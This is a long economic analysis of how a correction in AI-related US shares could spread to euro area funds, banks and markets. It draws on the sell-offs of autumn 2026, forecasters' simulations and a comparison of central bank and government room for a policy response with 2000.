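Insurers and pension funds can also need cash suddenly, even though their customers cannot easily withdraw money. For example, an insurer might own €1 billion of US shares and have a contract that protects it against a weaker dollar. If the dollar rises 5%, the shares gain €50 million in euros and the contract loses €50 million. The insurer must pay cash to cover that loss immediately, but it gets no cash from the gain until it sells the shares. It may therefore have to sell shares while their prices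 are falling. The ECB reports that such payments rose substantially after war broke out in the Middle East.

In the ECB's November 2025 *Financial Stability Review*, economists already expected non-banks to suffer losses if AI earnings disappointed, because their US investments were so large and concentrated. The November 2026 edition says the weaknesses are greater in some parts of the non-bank sector than in others. According to The Brussels Times, the ECB also described the safeguards for non-banks as "less developed" than those for banks.

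### How banks could suffer

Euro area banks owe more to funds and other non-banks than those firms owe them. A fall in asset prices could therefore hurt banks by reducing their funding as well as by causing losses on loans. Funds that need cash may withdraw deposits or stop renewing short-term loans to banks. Banks short of funding may then lend less to hedge funds, which have to sell investments to repay the banks. Those sales lower the value of the assets that other borrowers have pledged as security.

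The IMF has estimated the effect of a related shock, in which non-banks become riskier borrowers and use all the credit that banks have promised them. Capital ratios (capital as a percentage of risk-adjusted assets) would fall by more than one percentage point at banks holding about 30% of European bank assets and at banks holding about 10% of US bank assets.

A bank's capital ratio can fall without the bank losing money. A bank with €16 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets has a ratio of 16%. If non-banks borrow more from it and the loans become riskier, its risk-adjusted assets might grow to €107 billion, and the ratio would fall to about 15%. Most euro area banks could absorb that, since they have well over the minimum capital. The ECB calls them "well positioned" to withstand shocks.

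Individual banks can still make large losses on shares that are easy to sell. In 2021 Archegos, a US firm that invested one family's fortune, collapsed after making huge bets on a few companies with money from several banks. Each bank knew little about the firm's dealings with the others. When prices fell and Archegos could not pay, the banks rushed to sell the same shares and together lost more than $10 billion, of which Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

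## Market episodes: how far US falls have spread to Europe

Euro area shares can fall with US shares even if no fund has to sell, because investors often mark down both markets on the same news. Andersson and colleagues write that the two markets have historically been "very highly correlated" and that an AI bust "would not remain a US problem", but they don't say how high the correlation is or how far euro area shares would fall.

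### What a correlation measures

The correlation between two markets, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how reliably they move together, not how far. If euro area shares fell exactly 0.1% every time US shares fell 1%, the correlation would be 1, yet a 40% crash in the United States would mean a fall of only 4% in euro area shares. The slope, which is how far euro area shares typically move for each 1% move in US shares, is a better guide to losses.

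Correlation also rises in turbulent times even if the link between the markets has not changed. Suppose euro area shares move two-thirds as far as US shares each day, and local news moves them by about another 1% up or down. If US shares also move by about 1% on a typical day, the correlation is 0.55. If US moves double to 2%, they account for more of the movement in euro area shares and the correlation rises to 0.8, although the two-thirds response is unchanged.

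Forbes and Rigobon proposed a correction for this in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002):

corrected correlation = r / √(1 + d(1 − r²))

Here r is the correlation during the turmoil, and d is the proportional rise in the variance of the market where the turmoil began. Variance is the square of the typical move, so when moves double, variance quadruples and d is 3. An r of 0.8 then corresponds to a correlation in calm times of 0.8/√2.08, or about 0.55.

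The two economists applied the correction to the US crash of 1987, Mexico's devaluation in 1994 and the East Asian crisis of 1997, and found almost no increase in the underlying links between markets. They use "contagion" only for such an increase. The August post uses the word more loosely. Its argument doesn't depend on contagion in the strict sense, since an ordinary, permanent link between markets is enough to cause losses.

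The correction would have been substantial in November 2026. On 5 November the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, jumped from 16.6 to 28.2. That corresponds to a d of about 1.9, so the correction would reduce a measured correlation of 0.8 to about 0.62.

The formula assumes that the shock starts in one market and that nothing else moves both markets. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia argued in 2005 that tests of this kind can also miss real contagion. In the autumn of 2026, rising interest rates and expensive oil affected both the US and Europe, so not every shared fall started in the US.

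### Two earlier falls

| Period | US shares | Euro area shares | Euro area fall divided by US fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 to October 2002 | S&P 500: −49% | Euro Stoxx 50: about −60% | 1.2 |
| 27 January 2025 | S&P 500: −1.5% | Euro Stoxx 50: −0.6% | 0.4 |
| 14 September 2026 | Nasdaq 100: −1.2% in early trading | DAX: −0.5% | Not comparable |
| 20 November 2026 | S&P 500: −3.7% | Euro Stoxx 50: −2.8% | 0.8 |

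The Euro Stoxx 50 contains 50 of the euro area's largest companies, and the DAX contains 40 of Germany's. The dot-com bust probably overstates what a US fall alone would do to European shares today, because Europe had its own bubble then and its shares are now much cheaper than US shares. The bust looks like the strongest evidence for the economists because euro area shares fell even further than US ones. When Europe's bubble burst, Deutsche Telekom's shares lost more than 90% of their value, and the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology companies, did so badly that its operator closed it in 2003.

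The fall of 27 January 2025 comes closer to showing the effect of AI worries alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a capable AI model that it said was cheap to train, and investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, and the Philadelphia chip index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, fell 9%. Most other companies in the S&P 500 rose. The Euro Stoxx 50 barely fell, though shares in a few European companies dropped sharply.

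### The September sell-off

In mid-September 2026, AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the whole industry to slow down. The call brought them into conflict with the Trump administration and made investors doubt that the data-centre boom would last, according to 金融界. On 14 September the Philadelphia chip index fell 5.86%, its largest drop since 1 July. The same day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since October 2023, and oil reached $107 a barrel.

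The Nasdaq 100 fell to a six-week low in early trading, according to Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026). European technology shares fell too, but the DAX lost only 0.5%, according to Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Schwächer* (2026). The falls were brief, with Nvidia's shares reaching a new peak on 6 October and European technology shares peaking at about the same time. Euronews' *Deepening tech sell-off drags stocks lower as major markets slide* (2026) reports that technology shares were falling again by mid-October.

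### The November sell-off

The November fall was much larger and came in two stages. After Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, investors worried about government-ordered pauses in data-centre construction and about technology companies' heavy borrowing to pay for it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4%. The Philadelphia chip index lost 12.25%, and the memory-chip maker Micron more than 17%, according to Securities Times' *美股三大指数大幅收跌 AI产业链集体下挫* (2026).

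S&P 500 companies lost a record $2.9 trillion in market value that day, according to Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026). The loss was a record mainly because the market has grown so large. In percentage terms, the index fell further on each of two consecutive days in April 2025, and it lost more than 20% in one day in 1987.

The S&P 500 gained 1.3% on 11 November after CoreWeave reported strong results, but US shares then fell for four straight trading days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal, and the US financial regulator was then reported to be examining the company's accounting. On 20 November Nvidia fell another 14% and the S&P 500 closed at 6,910, which put the index into a correction, according to Xinhua's *U.S.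 stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

| Shares | Fall to the close on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | More than 40% from 6 October |
| STOXX Europe 600 Technology | More than 16% from early October |
| Nasdaq Composite | At least 16% from its peak |
| S&P 500 | About 13% from its peak |
| Euro Stoxx 50 | At least 4% from its peak |

The S&P 500 probably peaked a little above 7,900. 金融界 reported a 127% gain in September, which implies a peak of about 7,930 if measured from the lowest point during trading in October 2022. Measuring from that month's lowest close gives about 8,100, but the index would then have entered a correction before 20 November. If Nvidia made up about 8% of the index at the peak, as it did in late 2025, its fall alone accounts for about three percentage points of the index's 13% fall.

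The figure for the Euro Stoxx 50 is a minimum. *European Stocks Close Week Lower* (Joaquim, 2026) reports that the index closed at 6,212 on 26 June. It closed at 5,942 on 20 November. Its fall would count as a correction only if the index had peaked above 6,600 in the autumn.

Huang's return reversed part of the US losses. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and the company's shares rose 31% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). A share that falls from $100 to $60 and then gains 31% is worth about $79.

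The S&P 500 gained 5.6% that week, its largest weekly rise in more than a year (Sinkewicz, *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week*, 2026). It ended November down about 2.6% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*, 2026). On 1 December it closed at 7,404 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), and it was almost unchanged the next day. By then it had recovered nearly half of its loss and was about 7% below its peak.

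### What Europe did in November

European shares fell with US shares, but usually by less. On 5 November they gave up early gains and mostly closed lower, and technology and financial companies fell most (dpa-AFX's *European Markets Pare Early Gains, Close On Weak Note; Tech Stocks Tumble*, 2026). On 13 November European technology shares fell noticeably, while the wider market slipped slightly (Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Knapp behauptet*, 2026). The worst day was 20 November, when the Euro Stoxx 50 fell for the sixth day running and reached its lowest level since May (APA's *Europas Börsen tiefrot*, 2026).

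Daily comparisons are rough because European exchanges close at 11:30 a.m. New York time. On 25 November the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% during trading but closed only 0.25% lower (정, *美 나스닥, 장중 4%대 급락하다 0.62% 하락으로 마감*, 2026). European markets closed markedly lower that day (Dow Jones, *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Schwach*, 2026), probably because they shut before most of the US recovery. The day before, the Euro Stoxx 50's losses had widened once US trading began (*Europa-Schluss*, 2026), which suggests that the selling spread from the United States to Europe.

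Some of Europe's fall had other causes. APA quotes an analyst who blamed interest rates and the strong dollar as well as data centres and Nvidia. It also reports that investors expected two interest rate rises in the euro area by the end of 2027. The ratio of 0.8 for 20 November therefore probably overstates the effect of US shares.

If the ratios of 0.4 and 0.8 also held for a larger fall, a 30% drop in US shares would take roughly 12 to 23% off euro area shares. Two days are too few to establish that range, but both are consistent with the economists' claim that the euro area would not escape, and with euro area shares falling less than US shares.

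### How "old" is Europe's economy?

Andersson and colleagues are right that older industries give euro area investors some protection. On 20 November the drug maker Sanofi rose 1.4% and the food company Danone 0.9%. Outside the euro area, the UK's FTSE 100, which contains few technology companies, fell only 1%.

But some companies labelled "old economy" depend heavily on AI spending. Siemens Energy, which makes gas turbines and power grid equipment, and Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, both did well in the AI boom because data centres need so much electricity. Legrand, which supplies electrical fittings, and the cable maker Prysmian also sell to data centres.

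| Shares | 27 January 2025 | 21 November 2025 | 26 June 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (machines for making chips) | −7% | −5.7% | −1% | −8.7% |
| Siemens Energy | −20% | −6.7% | −5.6% | Clear fall |
| Infineon (chips) | No figure | No figure | −4.3% | −7.7% |
| Broad index | −0.6% | −0.3% | −0.9% | −2.8% |

In November 2025, investors were again doubting that AI spending would pay off. Siemens Energy fell 6.7% even though it had just announced its largest ever share buyback. The index figure is for the STOXX Europe 600, which includes companies outside the euro area, and comes from Kozlova, Cherian and Tharuniyaa (2025). The other November figures come from Advisor Perspectives (2025).

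ASML matters most for the Euro Stoxx 50, whose rules limit any company to 10% of the index at each regular review. If ASML was close to that limit, its 8.7% drop on 20 November accounted for about 0.9 percentage points of the index's 2.8% fall. The other 49 companies lost more than 2% on average. Some of them also depend on AI, but the fall clearly extended beyond those companies.

### Asian chip makers

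A US fall is more likely to spread to Asia than to Europe, because chip makers dominate several Asian markets. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, accounts for more than a third of the value of Taiwan's stock market. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips, have a similarly large role in South Korea's.

SK Hynix fell more than 13% in US trading on 5 November, according to Securities Times. Asian technology shares dropped the next morning, and Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell by up to 7% during the day, according to a headline in Euronews' Italian edition. The S&P 500 had lost far less. SK Hynix rose more than 7% on 27 November, when the Philadelphia chip index gained almost 5% (财闻's *AI交易回暖 美股集体收涨*, 2026).

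These companies sell the chips used in data centres, so a cut in data-centre spending would hurt their profits directly, and the link does not depend only on investors' mood. The cut would also affect Europe indirectly, because Asian chip makers are ASML's main customers.

### Withdrawals and credit

Markets showed little sign in November of the wider trouble that the economists fear most. Investors bought US government bonds, and the ten-year interest rate fell as low as 4.80% on 25 November. Bond funds that needed cash could therefore sell government bonds at rising prices, unlike in March 2020. The VIX closed at 28 on 5 November, far below its March 2020 peak of nearly 83.

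Some investors who had borrowed did sell. Andrew Slimmon, a fund manager at Morgan Stanley, said that a lot of "fast money" had "delevered out of tech", as quoted in Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). US investors' margin debt had grown to more than $1.5 trillion by September, according to 金融界. Investors also worried about AI companies' borrowing costs. But news reports of the sell-off describe no fund that stopped withdrawals and no large AI borrower that missed a payment.

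The evidence on euro area funds is incomplete because the ECB publishes data on withdrawals several weeks late. The sell-off was also short, as the S&P 500 started to rise again on the trading day after it entered a correction. The chain of withdrawals and forced sales that the economists describe would require a lasting fall.

There is even less evidence of damage to the wider economy. The Conference Board's index of US consumer confidence rose from 91.9 to 103.3 in November, though many people probably answered before the worst day. Investors still thought the US central bank would raise interest rates in December, so they did not expect the fall to cause a slump.

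### Was this the predicted correction?

The S&P 500 had a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10%, three months after Andersson and colleagues called one likely. This only slightly supports their reasoning, because the US market has had a correction about every two years. At that rate, the chance of one beginning in any three months is roughly one in eight, whatever happens to AI.

The rational theory, in which shares fall because AI spreads, doesn't explain this fall well. In November investors feared that politicians would slow the spread of AI, which would be bad for profits. The theory that investors were overoptimistic fits a little better, since reappointing one executive would not normally change a huge company's value by 31% in a day. But investors may have taken his return as a sign that Nvidia's accounting problems were minor.

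Interest rates are another possible explanation. In September the research firm Macro Risk Advisors had warned that a US rate rise could cause the S&P 500 to fall by about 10%, according to 金融界. Unlike the August post, that forecast included both a size and a cause.

Shares were still expensive after the correction, with a CAPE ratio in the high 30s in early December. If the five economists meant a fall of 10%, it has happened and spread to Europe as they said it would. If they meant something like the dot-com bust, the S&P 500 would have to drop to about 4,000.

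## Economic simulations and the room for a policy response

The S&P 500's 13% fall in the autumn of 2026 did little visible harm to the economy, but share prices began to recover within days of the worst losses. Andersson and colleagues expect a sharp correction to have severe consequences for the euro area but give no figure for the damage. Other forecasters have estimated that a fall in AI shares would reduce world output by 0.4% to 1.3% in the first year. The euro area economy grows by about 1% a year, so a loss near the top of that range could stop its growth.

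### What forecasters have estimated

Bloomberg's economists modelled a 20% fall in US share prices, together with a sharp rise in uncertainty, higher borrowing costs for companies relative to governments, and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. Bloomberg's Ana Galvao said in Yicai's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026) that this would lower world output by 1.3%, or about $1.6 trillion, in the first year and almost stall US growth. The loss could be larger if the fall in share prices disrupted the banks.

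The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its own simulation on 4 December. The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. If energy stayed expensive while share prices fell further and investors demanded higher risk premiums, growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026).

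| Estimate | Assumed shock | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | High energy prices, a further fall in shares worldwide, higher risk premiums | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares down 20%, dearer credit, a pause in data-centre investment | World output 1.3% lower in the first year, US growth close to zero |
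| Gita Gopinath, October 2025 | A fall in US shares as large as the dot-com bust | US growth 2 points lower, before any cut in investment |

Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, based her estimates for The Economist on a calculation rather than a full model. She put US households' losses at more than $20 trillion and foreign investors' at more than $15 trillion.

The OECD's scenario drew headlines similar to those about the August post. Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026) reported that the OECD had found a significant risk of an AI-fuelled crash. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, had told reporters that the risks were significant but that the organisation did not expect the scenario to happen.

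### Why the results differ

The OECD's and Bloomberg's estimates differ mainly in how quickly the loss occurs. In the OECD's scenario, two years of slower growth would leave world output about 1.3% below its expected level by 2028. Bloomberg finds the same loss in the first year alone. Its economists assume that data-centre investment stops. Stopping construction reduces output at once, whereas households take longer to adjust their spending.

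The OECD's December figure also includes the effect of expensive energy, which could be most of it, so it doesn't show how much an AI correction alone would reduce growth. In June the OECD (2026) modelled an energy shock without a share price crash, in which energy cost 50% more for over a year than futures markets implied. World growth in 2027 fell to 1.8%, compared with 3.1% in its main forecast. That 1.3-point loss is nearly twice the loss in December's combined scenario, so the OECD must now assume a milder energy shock or an economy better able to cope with one.

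It makes sense to model high energy prices and a market correction together, because expensive energy could cause the correction as well as make it more painful. Scarpetta wrote in June that if energy disruption lasted well into 2027, investment in energy-intensive AI would weaken and the risk of a fall in financial markets would grow, as quoted in Axios' *New forecasts lay out 2 rocky paths for global economy* (2026).

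The damage a model shows from a given shock also depends on its policy assumptions, and will be smaller if central banks cut rates and larger if they raise them to fight inflation. The ECB's staff conventionally keep interest rates and government budgets unchanged in their scenarios, as Newsquawk's *ECB Macro Projections (March 2026)* (2026) explains.

### Where the damage would come from

A rough calculation suggests that Bloomberg's figure is reasonable. Bloomberg's numbers imply a world economy of about $123 trillion. The hyperscalers were due to spend about $760 billion in 2026, so stopping all of that for a year would remove 0.6% of world output. A 20% fall in a US stock market worth $70 trillion would destroy $14 trillion of wealth. If shareholders cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $420 billion less, or another 0.3% of world output. The remaining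 0.4% or so would have to come from more expensive credit, lower confidence and the indirect effects of the other losses.

Investment is the largest part of this sum, even though the assumed pause would probably last less than a year. In its April *World Economic Outlook* (IMF, 2026), the IMF warned that even if AI delivered the expected productivity gains, stronger competition could reduce AI companies' profit margins, which could cut investment and set off an abrupt correction. This is one of the most plausible ways shares could fall even if AI succeeds, because it requires no change in the risk premium.

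Much of the lost investment would reduce output outside the United States. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, pointed out in March that the US AI boom depends heavily on imports. If a US company cancelled a $100 million data centre that would have contained $60 million of imported chips and equipment, US output would fall by $40 million and foreign output by $60 million. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) places most large suppliers outside the United States in Taiwan, South Korea and China, with the Dutch company ASML among the exceptions. The foreign losses would therefore fall mainly on Asia.

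The same figures give a rough idea of the effect on the euro area. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its growth fell from 2% to zero, that would explain 0.5 points of Bloomberg's 1.3%, and the rest of the world would have to lose about 1% of its output to explain the remainder. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) forecast euro area growth of 1.2% in 2027. A loss of about 1% would leave the economy almost stagnant, though the euro area would probably lose less than this average because it supplies fewer of the chips.

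That would be a serious slowdown but not a disaster on the scale of 2008. It supports the economists' view that the euro area would suffer, but "severe" is a fair description only if share prices fall by much more than 20% or the financial system adds to the damage.

### What the models leave out

Most models of the whole economy do not include investment funds that run short of cash or lenders that fail. Economists represent financial trouble in these models by choosing how much interest rates rise for risky borrowers. If they choose one percentage point, the model calculates the effect on investment. It cannot be used to estimate whether a wave of withdrawals from bond funds would have raised rates by one point or by four.

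Failures also make damage grow in jumps, whereas in many models a shock twice as large does about twice the harm. A lender with €100 million of loans and €10 million of capital can absorb a €5 million loss and carry on. But if it loses €11 million, it cannot repay all its creditors, and they may have to cut their own lending. A simulation that treats the second loss as just a larger version of the first will miss this jump in damage.

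The falling value of AI equipment could make such failures more likely. According to Yicai, the OECD cites preliminary evidence that AI data-centre infrastructure of a given quality has become 20% cheaper since 2023. Wear reduces the value of older equipment further. Owners who use it as collateral can then borrow less, and high interest rates make the problem worse. If they cancel later projects, there will also be less computing power in future, a loss that a simulation of one or two years largely leaves out.

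Models can exaggerate the damage from a crash if they hold policy fixed, because authorities normally respond. The economists' most worrying claim is about how much authorities could do in 2026.

### Interest rates in 2000 and 2026

Andersson and colleagues give no figures to support their claim that policymakers have "markedly less room" than in the dot-com years.

| | US, 2000 | US, recent | Euro area, 2000 | Euro area, recent |
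|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main central bank rate | 6.5% at its peak | 3.5 to 3.75% at the start of 2026 | 4.75% at its peak | 2% at the start of 2026 |
| Inflation | 3.4% | 2.7% in 2025 | 2.1% | 3.0% forecast for 2026 |
| Public debt, % of GDP | About 55% | Just over 120% in 2025 | About 69% | About 88% in 2025 |
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 2.3% surplus | Deficit of about 6% in 2025 | Deficit of about 1% | Deficit of about 3% in 2025 |

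The US debt figures are for the federal government. For the ECB, the table uses the rate that most influenced market rates at the time, which was the main refinancing rate in 2000 and is now the rate banks earn on their deposits at the central bank.

The Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates in January 2001. It had lowered its rate by 4.75 percentage points by the end of that year and reached 1% in June 2003, a total cut of 5.5 points. The ECB cut more slowly, from 4.75% to 2% over about two years. Share prices still fell until October 2002, but the cuts made borrowing cheaper for households and companies and probably helped keep the recession mild.

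Interest rates were already rising again in 2026. Major central banks had been tightening policy because expensive energy had pushed up inflation, and investors expected further increases, according to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review*. In FXStreet's *Euro area* (2026), analysts predicted in June that the ECB would raise rates by half a point during the year and then bring the deposit rate back to 2% by the summer of 2027. The OECD expects the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December and again early in 2027, Yicai reports.

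Even if both central banks had raised rates by a full point since January, their rates would still be nearly two points below their 2000 peaks. Repeating the 5.5-point cut would then take the US rate to about −0.9%, and the Federal Reserve has never set a rate below zero. The ECB could repeat its smaller cut of 2.75 points and stop just above zero. It has also used negative rates before, with a deposit rate of −0.5% from 2019 to 2022. The economists are therefore right that both central banks have less room to cut than in 2000, but this is a much bigger problem in the United States.

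### Could central banks cut while inflation is high?

Higher rates give central banks more points to cut, but they are high because of inflation, which is also a reason not to cut. A rule of thumb that the US economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows how the two effects compare:

change in interest rate = 1.5 × change in inflation + 0.5 × change in output relative to normal

The first number is larger than one so that interest rates rise by more than inflation does, which makes borrowing more expensive in real terms. Central banks do not follow the rule mechanically, but it describes their usual behaviour fairly well. Suppose a market fall reduces output by 1.3%, as in Bloomberg's scenario:

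| Change in inflation at the same time | Interest rate change under the rule |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 points | −1.4 points |
| No change | −0.65 points |
| Rises by 0.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Rises by 1.3 points | +1.3 points |

If expensive energy adds even half a percentage point to inflation, there is no longer a case for cutting rates. The last row uses the amount the OECD's June energy scenario added to world inflation in 2027. The OECD thought central banks would probably raise rates by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points in that scenario, less than the rule prescribes, because they often tolerate inflation they expect to pass.

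That tolerance has limits. In June the ECB expected euro area inflation to average 3.0% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027. Excluding energy and food, it expected 2.5% in both years, so the higher prices were not confined to fuel. The OECD forecasts that inflation in the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will still be 3.7% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

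A large enough market fall would probably solve part of this problem by itself, because people and companies would spend less, which would put downward pressure on prices. The OECD finds that the rush to build data centres has raised the prices of computer components, energy equipment and building materials, and a pause in construction would ease the shortages behind those increases. Inflation in the euro area would also depend on the exchange rate. If investors sold US assets and the dollar weakened, imported oil would become cheaper in euros, but a stronger dollar would make it more expensive.

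The dot-com years offer some reassurance. US inflation fell from 3.4% in 2000 to 1.6% in 2002. The ECB cut its rate by 2.75 points even though euro area inflation stayed slightly above its target of below 2% every year from 2000 to 2003. But inflation was then close to the target, and no war was disrupting energy supplies.

Investors still expected a US rate rise in December after the sell-off of November 2026, which suggests that a modest correction would not be enough to make central banks respond. They would probably respond to a fall severe enough to threaten a recession, though later and less forcefully than in 2001. The greatest danger is a fall that coincides with another rise in energy prices, because they might then have to choose between supporting the economy and controlling inflation.

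### How much could governments spend?

The US government could afford a generous response to the dot-com bust. Its budget went from a surplus of 2.3% of GDP in 2000 to a deficit of 3.3% in 2003, partly because of tax cuts and military spending. An equal swing today would produce a deficit of nearly 12% of GDP, a level last seen during the pandemic.

Larger debts also make higher interest rates more expensive. Once a government has replaced all its old bonds with new ones, each extra percentage point of interest costs it 1% of its debt every year. That annual cost is now about 1.2% of GDP for the United States, up from 0.55% in 2000. For the euro area as a whole, it has risen only from about 0.7% to 0.9%.

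Government debt varies widely across the euro area. Germany's was about 63% of GDP in 2025, not much higher than in 2000. Over the same period, France's roughly doubled to about 117%, and Italy's rose from 109% to about 137%. Germany could therefore support its economy far more easily than France or Italy, although a US stock market fall would hit all three.

The energy shock has used up some of the money that governments and households might have had for a crisis. The OECD, quoted by Xinhua, says the economy held up in 2026 partly by drawing down buffers that are "now wearing thin". Many households had drawn on their savings, and government support had added to the strain on public finances. The ECB considers budget cuts overdue. It also notes that investors who trade with borrowed money and react quickly to news have become more important in government bond markets.

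High debt does not necessarily prevent a government from borrowing in a crisis, and investors still wanted US government bonds during the November sell-off. In April 2025, however, US share prices and government bond prices fell together during the tariff turmoil. A government is more likely to keep investors' confidence if the crisis starts with a fall in AI shares than if it starts with doubts about its own policies.

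### Tools that do not depend on interest rates

The comparison with 2000 leaves out the tools that central banks have developed or greatly expanded since then. Central banks can use several of these to stop a financial panic while still fighting inflation.

The Bank of England showed in 2022 that a central bank can stop a chain of forced sales while tightening policy. UK pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices collapsed that September, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds in less than three weeks, giving the funds time to find cash. It then raised its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points because inflation was above 10%, and by January it had sold all the bonds it had bought. The pension funds' forced sales closely resemble those that Andersson and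 colleagues describe.

The method works best when the assets are sound and the problem is a temporary lack of buyers. It would not restore the value of AI companies that turned out to be less profitable than investors hoped. The ECB would also be unlikely to buy the hyperscalers' debt. In the past it bought corporate bonds only if the issuer was established in the euro area, so bonds issued directly by US parent companies did not qualify.

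Banks that are solvent but short of cash can borrow from their central bank if they provide good collateral, but investment funds generally cannot. In 2025 the Bank of England opened a lending facility for pension funds and insurers, for use when the government bond market is in serious trouble. The ECB has no equivalent for investment funds, so it would mostly have to help them indirectly, by lending to banks or buying bonds.

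Swap lines provide dollars, which the ECB cannot create. The ECB gives the Federal Reserve euros, receives dollars at the current exchange rate and lends them to euro area banks. Later they reverse the exchange at the same rate, so neither central bank loses money if the dollar moves. In the spring of 2020, foreign central banks had borrowed as much as $449 billion this way, about a third of it through the ECB. The lines would be useful in an AI correction because euro area investors own so many US assets. However, the dollars reach insurers and funds only if banks pass them on, and the Federal Reserve must be willing to keep the lines open.

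Regulators make banks build up extra capital, called buffers, in good times and can lower the requirement in bad ones. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets and its regulator lowers the requirement by one percentage point, €1 billion of capital becomes available to absorb losses or, if the bank must hold 10% capital, to support €10 billion of new loans. The ECB's wish to keep the buffers in place makes sense even though banks own few AI assets, because weak banks would turn a fall in share prices into a shortage of credit.

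### Rules for funds

Banks are far better protected than in 2000, but the August post is mainly about funds, for which the rules are less extensive. Supervisors check whether each fund can meet its savers' withdrawals. They have less power to act when many funds look safe individually but would all sell the same bonds at once. The ECB wants the rules for non-banks to take more account of such system-wide risks and to protect markets from a sudden shortage of buyers.

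Since April 2026, EU rules have required managers of most funds that allow withdrawals to choose at least two tools for handling them. One is swing pricing, which charges savers who leave for the cost of the sales they cause. If a fund's shares are worth €100 each but heavy withdrawals force it to sell assets at a 2% discount, a saver who leaves receives €98 per share. The remaining savers no longer bear the cost, so they have less reason to withdraw too. A fund can also require notice before a withdrawal or limit how much savers can take out in one day.

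A fund's manager usually decides when to use these tools, and may hesitate for fear of alarming customers. The ECB has therefore supported stress tests that cover banks and non-banks together, and a stronger role for the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, in coordinating national supervisors. Authorities could also make funds hold more cash or limit their borrowing. A cash requirement helps only if funds are allowed to use the cash in a crisis, since a fund that must restore its reserve immediately has to sell more assets. New EU rules usually take years to agree and apply, so they would do little to soften a fall in the next few months.
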